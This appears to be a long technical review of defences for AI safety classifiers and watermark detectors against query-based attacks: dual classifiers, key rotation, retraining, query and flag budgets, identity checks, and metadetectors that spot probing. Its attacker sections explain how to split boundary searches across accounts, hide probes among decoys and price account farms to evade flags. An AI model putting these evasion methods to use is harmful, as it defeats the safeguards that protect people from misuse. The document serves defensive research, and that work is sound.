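| Both must approve | 0% | 0% | 0.05–0.10% | 2 |

Choosing the decision boundary at random for each query does little against an attacker who is willing to retry. If an evasion works half the time, getting eight answers takes 16 tries on average, with eight of them flagged. Fixing the boundary for each account stops retries from working, but the evasion then works every time on half of the accounts, and an attacker whose account isn't one of them can open another.

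Requiring both classifiers to approve also reveals less to an attacker during the search. With a random choice, an attacker who has learned to fool A sees his success rate rise from zero to a half, so he knows he can move on to B. When both must approve, he can't tell fooling A alone from fooling neither, provided the operator hides which classifier blocked the request. However, requiring both also gives him consistent answers, so each measurement takes fewer queries. I expect hiding his partial progress to matter more, but nobody has published a comparison.

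The stricter rule needs more computing and produces more false positives. To keep the total false positive rate at 0.05%, the operator has to loosen both classifiers, which loses some of the protection. The gain also depends on how often the two disagree. If 60% of the evasions that fool A also fool B, requiring inputs to pass both stops only 40% of them. Two classifiers trained in similar ways on similar data probably share many weaknesses, so the operator should make the second as different from the first as she can.

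*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes watermarking each answer with a key chosen at random from a pool. The detector tests text against all the keys and accepts it only if exactly one matches. A forger who has studied many answers has learned a mixture of keys, so the forged text tends to match several or none. With four keys, the success rate for forging watermarks on harmful text fell from as high as 87% to as low as 1%.

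Their proof promises less than the experiments show. If each of *r* keys matches a forged text independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly one matches is at most

(1 − 1/*r*)^(*r* − 1)

which is 42% for four keys and never falls below 37%, however many keys the provider adds. The bound doesn't depend on how many answers the forger has collected, which is unusual and useful. But it fails if he can sort the answers by key, and the whole design assumes that he can't query the detector. Independence is easy to arrange for keys, which the provider draws at random, and very hard to arrange for classifiers that have to recognise the same harmful requests.

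### Retrain on attacks, then replace the classifier

Anthropic's third preliminary finding is that training a classifier on successful attacks may help it detect new attacks produced in the same way. The operator can produce these examples herself by attacking her own classifier, where nobody will ban her and she can see the scores. At the February attack's price of $330, a hundred runs would cost $33,000, plus staff time to build the software.

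She should keep some of the attacks out of training and test on them, because a classifier that has memorised its training examples will pass a test on those examples. She should also rerun the attack from the beginning on the retrained classifier. The old attacks may all fail while a new search succeeds after just as many queries, in which case the retraining has removed particular evasions without making others harder to find.

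Retraining also replaces the boundary, so an attacker halfway through a search may have to start again. A search that takes 660,000 queries lasts 33 days if the attacker can send only 20,000 a day without attracting attention. If the operator replaces the classifier every two weeks, and nothing learned about the old one helps against the new one, the attacker never finishes.

That condition is hard to meet, because a new version trained from the same base model on mostly the same data will share many of the old one's weaknesses and may leave the attacker with most of his progress. The operator can measure this before release by collecting inputs that evade the old version and counting how many also evade the new one.

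Frequent replacement also brings back the retry problem at a slower pace. Suppose each new version has an independent 5% chance of allowing some harmful request that the others block. Over a year of fortnightly replacements, the chance that at least one version allows it is

1 − 0.95^26 ≈ 74%

An attacker who saves failed requests and resends them after each update will eventually get one through. The operator should therefore archive every known attack and not release a version that allows an attack the previous version blocked.

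Testing may limit how often an operator can replace the classifier more than training does. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their system for more than 1,700 hours in total. Repeating that every two weeks would take about 45,000 hours a year, or more than 20 full-time testers. An operator who replaces the classifier that often will have to rely on automated tests for most versions, which are good at finding known kinds of attack.

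Even watermark owners, who can draw a new key instantly, have no clear rule for when to do so. Aremu and colleagues object that changing keys after a certain number of samples makes them harder to manage, and that the best number is unclear. For a safety classifier, it makes sense to base replacement on how many answers suspicious accounts have collected rather than on a fixed schedule. An operator who has measured how fast a surrogate improves with more answers can replace the classifier when those accounts together have enough to build a useful surrogate. The operator should also replace it when a working evasion becomes public.

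### A fresh secret for every image

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, October 2026) presents a watermark for AI-generated images that in effect has a new decision boundary for every image. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns a list of random numbers (16,384 in version 2.1) into an image. The provider hides the watermark by setting the signs of those numbers according to a secret code instead of at random. To check an image, the detector runs the generator in reverse to estimate the starting numbers, then compares their signs with the code.

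An attacker who knows that the mark is in the signs can flip the signs of the numbers closest to zero with very small changes. Lee and Chang had earlier worked with two colleagues on a defence that hides the signs by rotating the list with a secret matrix *A*. They proved that this works against attackers who have no access to the detector.

It fails when the attacker can query the detector, because *A* never changes. Lee and Chang showed that an attacker can recover *A* from about *d*² queries, where *d* is the length of the list. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 that is 268 million queries, which took 23 hours on five graphics processors in their simulation. The average similarity between the recovered directions and the true ones was 0.87 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing gives less than 0.01. The result depended on how many errors the detector tolerated. The attacker needs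 to do this only once, and can then remove the mark from every later image with little effort.

Their new scheme adds a second rotation that the provider uses only once. For each image, the provider

1. draws a fresh random number *r*;
2. writes *r* into the signs of the first half of the list, using a code that looks random and survives some errors;
3. fills the signs of the second half with a pattern computed from *r* and a secret key;
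4. rotates the second half with a matrix *B* generated from *r*;
5. rotates the whole list with the long-term matrix *A*.

The detector undoes *A*, reads *r* from the first half, rebuilds *B* and undoes it, then returns a positive result if the signs of the second half match the expected pattern closely enough. Encrypted messaging often works the same way, using a long-term key only to deliver a one-time key.

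The detector outputs "no" if either half contains too many errors, and the proof depends on setting a higher limit for the first half than for the second. An attacker who doesn't know the rotations can't target one half, so any change he makes spreads evenly over both. A change strong enough to push the first half over its limit will almost certainly push the second over too. In practice, the verdict therefore depends only on the second half, which *B* protects. The attacker's queries reveal almost nothing about *A*, and what they reveal about *B* is useless for the next image, which has a different *B*.

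Lee and Chang first prove this for truly random rotations and codes. They then show that an attacker who did better against the real scheme could tell its pseudorandom parts from true randomness, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. So no efficient attacker of this kind who makes a change of size *ε* can do better than someone who adds plain random noise of size √2 × *ε*.

The factor of √2 accounts for an attacker who manages to work out which directions belong to which half and puts the whole change into one half. That half then receives twice the energy it would get from noise of the same size spread over all directions. Energy grows with the square of size, so the spread-out noise has to be √2 times larger to match it.

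In their tests, the attack that had recovered *A* from the older defence reached a similarity of at most 0.01 against the new scheme. The extra steps added 0.1 seconds to the 2.5 seconds it took to generate an image.

The guarantee covers batched queries, all chosen before the attacker sees any answers. Lee and Chang argue that this is realistic because he can split a batch across many accounts. In their model, he also receives the image he wants to clean only after his queries are finished, so the proof doesn't cover someone who queries the detector about that image. They leave open whether the guarantee extends to an attacker who adapts each query to the last answer, and sketch a possible attack in which he learns *B* for one image, then probes only in directions that *B* doesn't affect until he finds *A*. This would still take on the order of *d*² queries. They expect that stopping him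 would require removing the long-term rotation entirely, and suggest rate limits and monitoring in the meantime.

A safety classifier can't use this scheme directly, because harmful requests come from the attacker and contain nothing from the provider. The scheme requires the provider to put the secret into each image before the attacker receives it. The detector can use a different *B* for every image only because each image contains its own *r*.

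The operator could rotate the classifier's internal representation of each request with a secret matrix, but that wouldn't hide anything. For the classifier *f* to keep working, she has to undo the rotation or train the classifier to expect it, and the verdict comes out the same:

*f*(*A*⁻¹(*Ax*)) = *f*(*x*)

The attacker sees only which requests pass, so he faces the same boundary as before. The secret rotation in watermarking changes which images count as marked, but it has no equivalent here because whether a request is dangerous doesn't depend on a secret.

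The defender could still draw a different classifier for every conversation, as long as all of them recognise harmful requests. But that requirement means she can hide little from an attacker. If two classifiers each catch 99% of harmful requests, they can disagree on at most 2% of them, and every disagreement is a harmful request that one of the two would let through.

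## Set query budgets and tie them to identities

An operator who can't hide the decision boundary can still limit how often each user tests it. A query budget caps the queries or flags that one user, or a group of linked users, may accumulate. The operator has to choose what to count, whose counts to combine, when to discard old counts and what to do when someone reaches the cap. A badly chosen budget can shut out a harmless business within a day and cost an attacker only a few hundred dollars.

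### Thirty queries a day

Watermarking researchers tried a strict cap in BOWS-2, the second "Break Our Watermarking System" contest. According to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, a group within the European research network ECRYPT ran it from July 17, 2007 to April 17, 2008. Participants had online access to the detector and tried to remove Broken Arrows watermarks from images.

The Broken Arrows detector measures an image against a set of secret patterns, which gives a short list of numbers *r*. It then compares the direction of *r* with several secret directions *k*, each of length 1, and returns yes if the angle to any of them is small enough:

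|*r*·*k*| / ‖*r*‖ > cos *θ*

The images that pass form cones around the secret directions. To mark an image, the owner moves it into the nearest cone, as far as possible from the surface. *Broken Arrows* explains that the designers also altered and randomised the shape of these regions for security.

Quiring and colleagues describe three episodes with different kinds of access. In the first, the organisers capped queries at 30 per internet address per day (Westfeld, 2009, *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2*). They lifted the cap in the second so that participants could try sensitivity attacks, which reveal up to one bit per query. Broken Arrows had other countermeasures against these attacks, but Westfeld found a way around them.

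| Episode | What participants had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 queries a day from each address | The watermark proved very robust |
| 2 | No daily cap | Westfeld circumvented the remaining countermeasures |
| 3 | 10,000 marked images and the published algorithm | Participants exploited the many images marked with one key |

Furon, who co-designed Broken Arrows, later worked with Xie and Fontaine to repair it. *Better security levels for broken arrows* (Xie, Furon and Fontaine, 2010) concluded that the flaws from the last two episodes ruled out using the scheme to trace leaked copies to individual customers. They proposed a different way of embedding the mark and settings that leave a fainter trace. They report in the abstract that these changes were enough to counter the known attacks.

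The organisers removed the cap, so the contest doesn't show whether a participant could have got past it, but arithmetic suggests that one could have by using many addresses. The full sensitivity attack on a 10,000-pixel image takes about 100,000 queries. At 30 queries a day per address, that would take just over nine years from one address and just over three days from 1,000.

Even the nine-year figure is misleading, because an attacker who accepts a worse image needs far fewer queries. One address could send the 2,500 queries needed for a rough removal in 83 days, well within the nine months of the contest.

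The first BOWS contest, in 2005 and 2006, also began with a query cap. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2008) notes that this initially ruled out oracle attacks. But *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) explains how the team that won the first phase learned a lot from very few queries. They submitted images so badly damaged that only one kind of watermark could have survived. When the detector still found the watermark, the team knew which kind it was. According to the paper, a person who knows common watermark designs can do this with dozens of queries, while an automatic method needs hundreds or thousands. A cap of 30 queries a day would delay such a person by a few days.

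Comesaña and Pérez-González avoided the cap altogether in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (2007). They guessed that the detector decoded a hidden message and compared it with a fixed one. They found a public version of the decoder and tried one key after another on the contest's three images until all three gave the same message. After nine days of computing, they had the key, number 7,168, and the message, "BOWS*". They could then run the detector on their own computers and query it as often as they liked. Similarly, a query budget can't limit how often an attacker queries a good surrogate for the classifier.

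### Broken Arrows against newer watermarks

In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) tested Broken Arrows again and compared it with two watermarks based on neural networks. They marked 200 photographs with each method, made all three marks equally faint, and set all three detectors to a false positive rate of one in a million. Then they ran a current label-only attack with a budget of 2,000 queries per image.

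To remove the mark from every image, the attack had to distort Broken Arrows images nearly 15 decibels more than the others, an average squared change about 30 times as large. Gesny and Giboulot suggest that the neural detectors have blind spots, where a tiny change to an image reverses the detector's decision, because their designers trained them on a finite set of images. The mathematical shape of the Broken Arrows detector rules out such spots.

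The result doesn't overturn the contest's, because Gesny and Giboulot used a new key for every image, whereas the contestants had many images marked with the same key. Also, 2,000 queries is far fewer than an attacker without a daily cap could send. Broken Arrows did worse than one of its rivals, Videoseal, against some attacks that damage the image more. These attacks rebuild the image with another neural network without querying the detector, so a query budget can't stop them.

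Safety classifiers learn their boundaries from examples, as the neural watermark detectors do, and probably have blind spots too. A budget of 2,000 queries that protects a hand-designed detector may be far too high for a trained one. Operators therefore have to base their budgets on attacks against their own classifiers.

### Which searches can an attacker split?

An attacker with 1,000 accounts can work 1,000 times as fast only if he can write his queries in advance, because he can then divide them among the accounts and collect the answers in any order. In an adaptive search, he has to wait for earlier answers before choosing each query. Lee and Chang give this as one reason for designing their watermark against fixed lists of queries.

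Many searches fall between these extremes. Suppose an attacker wants to find a threshold to one part in 1,024. He can test all 1,023 dividing points at once, or halve the interval ten times, or do something in between. If he sends *m* queries in each round, the interval shrinks by a factor of *m* + 1 per round, so he needs *R* rounds with

(*m* + 1)^*R* ≥ 1,024

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries |
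|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

An attacker who uses two rounds instead of ten needs about six times as many queries. Someone with many accounts and little time might accept that.

Most of the sensitivity attack can run in parallel. The attacker needs about 20 queries in a row to reach the boundary. After that he can measure all 10,000 pixels at the same time, with ten successive queries for each, so the 100,000 queries take only about 30 rounds. If each answer takes five seconds and he has about 3,300 addresses, he can finish within minutes while sending no more than 30 queries from each address. Comesaña and Pérez-González point out that their own attack could be split in the same way among several attackers if each had a detector.

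In general, a search with *Q* queries in *R* rounds, spread over *A* accounts that may each send *b* queries a day, takes at least as long as the larger of

*Q* / (*A* × *b*) days and *R* × (time per answer)

Using more accounts doesn't speed up a search in which every query depends on the last answer. At five seconds per answer, such a search takes almost six days for 100,000 steps. If the operator delays each answer to one minute, it takes 69 days. But the attacker can carry the search from one account to the next, so a cap of 30 queries per account won't stop him if he can get enough accounts. Slowing down only the accounts with many flags won't work either, because he will switch to a new one. The operator could instead give new accounts a small budget and raise it as they build up a harmless record, though this would also restrict honest newcomers.

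### Public watermark detectors

How much access to allow is a practical question again because companies are opening watermark detectors to the public. Google's SynthID marks content made by its Gemini models. Lee and Chang report that the public can already query a SynthID detector and that Google has announced a programming interface for it, which would make it easy to send many queries. Anthropic has announced one for its text watermarks. Lee and Chang attribute the trend partly to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. They also mention a popular open-source imitation of SynthID's detector, which anyone can query without limit.

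How much query access helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) compares attackers who have no access to the detector, attackers who can only query it, and attackers who can read its keys. Query access raised the success rate of watermark removal by a few percentage points and let the attacker stop sooner, with less damage to the text. Only the published keys directly enabled forgery. A query cap on a text watermark detector may therefore protect less than expected, since removal works fairly well without any queries.

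Some watermarks can be attacked with so few queries that no tolerable cap would help. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) considers watermarks in computer code, where a file may have only 10 to 30 places that can carry the mark. An attacker can change these one at a time and query the detector after each change, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of places. Even under BOWS-2's limit of 30 queries a day, an attacker could finish one to three files a day from a single address. The paper suggests caps and the removal of duplicate queries as further measures, but its main solution is to let only the provider run the detector, which isn't an option for the operator of a safety classifier.

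*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* proposes giving a text two watermarks, one for a public key and one for a private key. Anyone can test for the public mark, while the provider tests for both and compares their strength. The two should be about equally strong in genuine text, so a much weaker public mark suggests that someone has tried to remove it. An operator may be able to adapt this idea by running a second safety classifier that never blocks anything and only adds flags to the user's account. An attacker who has learned to evade the first classifier would keep using up his budget without knowing it. The second classifier would also record some of the successful evasions that an ordinary flag count misses.

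### What to count and when to forget

A cap on flags inconveniences ordinary customers less than a cap on all queries. The operator can also count queries that land near the decision boundary on either side, including the near misses that the classifier allows, which a careful attacker collects. The count should be a total rather than a share of the user's traffic, because an attacker can lower the share by adding irrelevant queries, but not the total. Quiring and colleagues protected a decision tree by measuring the share of each user's queries that fell close to its boundaries and cutting off anyone whose share exceeded 30%. On their smallest dataset, an attacker got around this by sending 40 random queries for each real one, and copied the whole tree with 4,412 queries instead of 108.

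Limiting total flags creates a different problem, because harmless users accumulate flags too. Suppose a harmless user sends 1,000 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them, which averages one flag every two months. The operator closes any account that reaches ten flags. An attacker has 1,000 accounts and needs 330,000 flags to complete a search. He knows the rule and stays just below the limit when that helps him. The outcome depends heavily on when old flags expire.

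| Rule | Harmless user | Attacker with 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The count returns to zero every month | Almost never loses the account | Finishes in about 3 years |
| Flags never expire | Loses the account after 20 months on average | Gets 10,000 flags, 3% of what he needs |
| The count falls by one every month | Almost never loses the account | Finishes in about 27 years |

The last rule treats harmless users almost as well as a monthly reset does and delays the attacker about nine times as long. It works because harmless users collect flags slowly and steadily, while an attacker has to collect a great many to complete a search. The example assumes that mistaken flags are independent of one another, which is too optimistic. A virologist may have 5% of his requests flagged, and would reach ten flags after about 200 requests under any of these rules.

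At the ordinary error rate, a business that sends a million requests a month gets 500 mistaken flags and reaches ten in about 15 hours. For such customers, the operator has to count flags per end user, for instance by asking the business to attach an anonymous identifier to each request. Otherwise, one malicious customer of a chatbot company could also use up the company's whole budget and get it suspended.

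### Whose counts to add together

An attacker will get more of whatever unit the operator counts queries by, so the operator wants a unit that is hard to get in quantity. But units that are harder to get also tend to cover more people each.

| Counted together | How an attacker gets another | Harmless people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Rents one | Everyone on a university or office network |
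| Account | Signs up again | Few |
| Payment method | Uses another card | Families and small teams that share a card |
| Organisation | Registers a company or joins an existing customer | All its employees and customers |
| Linked group | Avoids sharing any detail the operator can see | People whom the operator links by mistake |

It makes sense to keep several counts at once and use milder measures for the broader ones. Ten flags on one account could lead to its suspension. A hundred flags across accounts that share a card could lead to a review by a person, who can tell a research group from a single attacker. Operators can also link accounts that send similar queries, which requires comparing the content of queries as well as counting them.

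### What a search costs in accounts

The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers used 660,000 queries. If half the queries in a search of that size were flagged, and each account were closed after ten flags, the attacker would need 33,000 accounts. At $1 each, those would cost $33,000.

The figures of one half and one dollar are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that every flag counts, that the ban takes effect immediately, and that the operator never links the accounts. The next table changes two of the numbers.

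| Flags before the account closes | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110,000 | $110,000 | $2.2 million |
| 10 | 33,000 | $33,000 | $660,000 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $3,300 | $66,000 |
| 500 | 660 | $660 | $13,200 |

The bottom row matters even to an operator whose official limit is ten flags. If a person has to confirm each ban and takes a day to do it, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries that day may collect 500 flags before the account closes. The delay then reduces his costs by a factor of 50. The operator can prevent this by suspending the account automatically at ten flags and having a person decide afterwards whether to restore it. Harmless users will sometimes lose access for a day, but that is better than losing it permanently because of a classifier's mistakes.

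At these prices, a flag budget would stop a curious amateur but not a well-funded group. The labour of creating accounts may deter more people than the money. Creating 33,000 accounts at one a minute, day and night, would take 23 days, and a burst of sign-ups on that scale gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. To raise the price further, the operator has to make each new identity harder to obtain.

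### Bans and identity checks

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company enforces its limits. When its monitors flag a biology answer as unsafe, they block it and start an automated review, followed by a human review if necessary. OpenAI may suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the approach in *Risky Business* but thought the real test would be how the protections performed in practice.

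The threat of a police report is a stronger deterrent than the threat of losing an account, because a lost account costs an attacker a fixed sum, while an investigation could end the whole attempt and lead to prosecution. The threat only works if the operator can identify the attacker, and an email address and a rented internet connection may not be enough to do that.

Anthropic checks identities before it loosens its safeguards for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded in October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

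| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing power grids or payment networks |
| Open to individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

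Verification makes an account worth stealing, because an attacker could skip the ID check by buying a stolen key. The programme's other conditions partly address this risk. Organisations on the Defense tier must use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys on that tier. The Red Team tier also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

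Trusted access also makes it easier to set a tight budget for everyone else. Security and biology researchers collect the most mistaken flags, so once they move to a tier with looser classifiers, the operator can lower the limit for ordinary accounts without suspending as many harmless users. The trusted tier still needs a budget, because verified users can misuse their access or lose control of their accounts. Anthropic prohibits some activities on every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and reserves the right to withdraw access.

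### The burden on researchers

OpenAI has similar programmes for biology, but they mainly serve institutions. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for details about themselves and their intended uses. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". That programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

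Rules that tie access to institutions can shut out researchers whose institution has no account. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user who identifies as a virologist in Taiwan says their research questions were blocked on a personal account and their university has no institutional account through which to apply. This single report doesn't show how common the problem is, but the rules make it predictable.

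Independent security researchers do somewhat better under Anthropic's programme, since they can apply for the Defense tier on their own, though they can't get the Red Team tier. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can get the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, and provides public information about its services and recent evidence of its work. Approved users may still run into mistaken blocks. Waiting times also matter more in security than in most fields. A two-day wait is tolerable for planned work, but someone responding to a break-in needs to have applied beforehand.

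Both the identity check and the records reduce users' privacy. Anthropic requires data retention by default for everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations. It also requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, which would help large companies more than individuals.

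Watermarking researchers have faced the same conflict between privacy and oversight. *VOW* (2026) presents a way to check a text for a watermark without showing the text to the detection service. Because the service can't read the queries, it can't look for suspiciously similar ones, but it can still count how many each account sends.

A safety classifier has to read every request, but the operator doesn't have to store it. To enforce a flag budget, the operator needs only a number for each user, the dates of the flags and a way to recognise the same person on a second account. An outside company could check each user's ID and give the operator a code that is always the same for that person but doesn't reveal their name. The operator could then enforce a budget per person without holding anyone's passport. However, the operator could no longer report an attacker to the police directly, unless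 the outside company kept the name and released it under a court order.

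## Detect probing across many queries

An attacker with enough accounts can stay within the query budget on each one. The queries still share patterns, because finding the decision boundary requires testing inputs close to it, and most tests are small changes to earlier ones. A metadetector looks for these patterns. Watermarking researchers worked out the statistics, and since 2019 others have applied the idea to image classifiers and then to language models.

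### Counting queries near the boundary

*Are you threatening me?* (Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2014) proposes two metadetectors for watermarking. The simpler one counts the queries that land close to the decision boundary. Honest users mostly submit files that are clearly marked or clearly unmarked, whereas nearly all the queries in a sensitivity attack land near the boundary.

Suppose 1% of honest queries fall within a narrow band around the boundary. The chance that exactly five out of ten honest queries do is

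252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^−8

or about one in 40 million. Ten queries are therefore enough to catch an attacker who does nothing to hide. Barni and colleagues likewise found that a few observations were enough.

An attacker can hide by mixing his probes with decoys, ordinary queries that teach him nothing. If a share *f* of his queries are probes, *N* queries will include about *fN* more near the boundary than an honest user would send. An honest user's count varies by chance by about √(0.01*N*). If the operator raises an alarm when the excess is five times that size, she catches him after about

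*N* = 25 × 0.01 / *f*² queries

| Share of queries that are probes | Queries before the alarm | Probes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 250 |
| 0.01% | 25 million | 2,500 |

Each tenfold increase in probes requires a hundred times as many queries. To learn the sign of every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image, the attacker would need 400 million queries, which would cost $200,000 at a twentieth of a cent per query.

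That figure assumes the operator knows exactly how often honest users send queries near the boundary. With a safety classifier, that rate varies from person to person. A virologist might send 5% of his queries near the boundary, while a poet might send none. If the operator tolerates 5% from everyone, an attacker can make one query in twenty a probe indefinitely. His 10,000 probes then take 200,000 queries and cost $100. He can also move to a new account, where the count restarts at zero.

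### Finding queries that lie on a line

Barni and colleagues' other test looks at how the queries relate to each other. To find the boundary, an attacker usually takes a marked image *y*₁ and an unmarked image *y*₂ and submits mixtures of the two:

*y*₃ = *ψy*₁ + (1 − *ψ*)*y*₂ + noise

Here *ψ* is a number between 0 and 1, and the noise comes from rounding. All these images lie on the line between *y*₁ and *y*₂. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues point out in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* that virtually all oracle attacks search along lines like this.

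The metadetector compares two explanations of a batch of queries. It finds the honest explanation that fits best, in which the images are unrelated, and the attack explanation that fits best, in which they lie on a line. Then it calculates

*Λ* = log P(queries | best attack explanation) − log P(queries | best honest explanation)

and raises an alarm if *Λ* exceeds a threshold. In a simulation with 20,000 numbers per image, three queries were enough. The test missed about one attack in 10^50 with a false alarm rate of about one in 10^20. These extreme figures depend on treating images as lists of independent random numbers, which real photographs aren't.

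Decoys make the calculation much harder, because the operator doesn't know which queries belong to the line. For a batch of just 50 queries, checking every possible subset would take 892 years at a million calculations a second. Tondi and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. Suppose *y*₃ is the midpoint of *y*₁ and *y*₂, and consider the mixture

½*y*₁ + ½*y*₂ − *y*₃

The images cancel and leave only the rounding noise, which would not happen with three unrelated images. The operator therefore looks for the mixture of queries that varies least, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. The variance of that mixture is the smallest eigenvalue of the queries' covariance matrix, a table showing how each pair of queries varies together. A computer can find it for 80 queries in about a millisecond. If the images have a variance of 10 and the noise a variance of 1, any mixture of unrelated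 images has a variance of about 10, while the midpoint mixture has a variance of 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. Decoy queries can't hide the midpoint mixture, because the lowest-variance mixture gives them a weight of zero.

In a simulation with 400 components per image, the tests could detect three queries on a line among 297 decoys. They get worse as the number of queries approaches the number of components, because some mixture of unrelated images will then nearly cancel by chance. The operator also has to choose how many queries to test together. If the batches are too large, the attacker may finish before she tests one, but if they are too small, he can spread out his probes so that no batch contains enough of them.

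Results on real photographs were weaker. Tondi and colleagues cut photographs into small blocks and tested batches of eight queries, four of them on a line. They measured how well the smallest eigenvalue separated attacks from honest use on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 0.69 (complete separation). Separation was 0.15 for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 0.26 for blocks of 64 by 64, so it would probably be higher for whole images.

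The line test doesn't depend on accounts. If an attacker shares a detector with other users, the other users' queries act as decoys, and the mathematics stays the same. An operator can therefore test everybody's queries together, and an attacker can't avoid the test by opening more accounts.

Two sentences have no obvious halfway point between them, so an operator can't apply the line test directly to prompts. She can still look for related queries from different accounts, but she needs another way to measure how closely they are related.

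### A margin around a learned boundary

Counting queries near the boundary carries over more easily because it needs only the classifier's score. Quiring and colleagues used such a count to protect decision trees, which sort inputs into regions, called leaves, through a series of simple tests. They defined a band, called a security margin, along the edges of each leaf and set its width according to how the training data was spread there. Averaged over all the leaves, the share of honest users' queries that fell in the margin never exceeded 20%, below the 30% that triggered the alarm.

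They tried two responses to an alarm. Blocking the attacker stopped him after 38 to 978 queries, depending on the dataset. Random answers wasted more of his time, because his program searched for boundaries that didn't exist, and he had learned nothing more after a million queries. But random answers are too risky for a safety classifier. Tondi and colleagues suggest switching to a more complicated detection function, which is safer if the replacement is at least as strict. A language model operator could do this by running an additional classifier on the suspected queries.

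The margin worked better when attackers knew less about the data. Random decoys tend to miss many leaves, so the share of probes in those leaves stays high. An attacker with some of the training data can write decoys that reach every leaf. The table shows how much of each tree attackers copied with 40 decoys per probe.

| Dataset | Random decoys | Decoys from 10% of the training data | Decoys from 50% of the training data |
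|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Carseats | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| College | 8% | 29% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 48% | 46% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 11% | 43% | 100% |

The last column is probably the most relevant to language models. Researchers have published large collections of real conversations with chatbots, so an attacker has plenty of realistic decoys.

### Matching similar images

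In 2019 Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed detecting attacks on image classifiers by looking for similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) explains that an encoder turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The system compares each new list with earlier ones from the same account and raises an alarm if too many are close. An attacker could avoid detection by splitting the queries between several accounts.

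Blacklight, a later system, compares queries from all users. It rounds each image's pixel values, cuts the image into short strips and computes a hash of each strip. A hash is a short code, and identical rounded strips get the same one. If enough of an image's codes match those of an earlier query in a shared database, Blacklight treats both as part of an attack. For speed, it compares only a random selection of the codes.

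In 2023 an attack called OARS defeated both systems by using their reactions to determine how different its queries had to be from one another to avoid detection. A metadetector that responds immediately gives an attacker more yes-or-no answers to learn from. The operator can limit what the attacker learns by acting on alarms after a random delay or in batches, but an attacker who finds an evasion before the operator acts still gets the model's response.

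She can also treat less similar images as related, but this catches more honest users. A security camera, for example, sends thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues therefore add a check on the order of the classifier's scores. In an attacker's search, each query depends on the result of the last one, so the scores tend to follow a pattern over time. They expect no such pattern in the camera's frames. Their system first groups similar queries, using secret randomness so that an attacker can't predict which images will count as similar. It then tests each group for the pattern. Its false positive rate was at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier system. It detected all the standard attacks they tried and also withstood OARS.

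A false positive rate of 6% is still far too high for a language model, but the operator could use the same check to narrow a list of suspects, since the operator has the classifier's scores even when users see only verdicts. A template applied to thousands of documents should give scores in no particular order, while scores from an attacker's search move towards the threshold. The check would be less reliable when someone keeps rewording a blocked question, because an honest user's scores would probably also fall with each attempt.

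### Grouping requests from all users

Similar wording can also link language-model requests from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that detects attackers who divide a hacking task among several accounts. The paper cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty victims and split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

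The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary safety classifier gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor compares this list with the average of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests from any user. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
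4. The cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. If the highest scores add up to more than a threshold, or the new request is itself suspicious, the monitor sends the evidence to a second language model.
5. That model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

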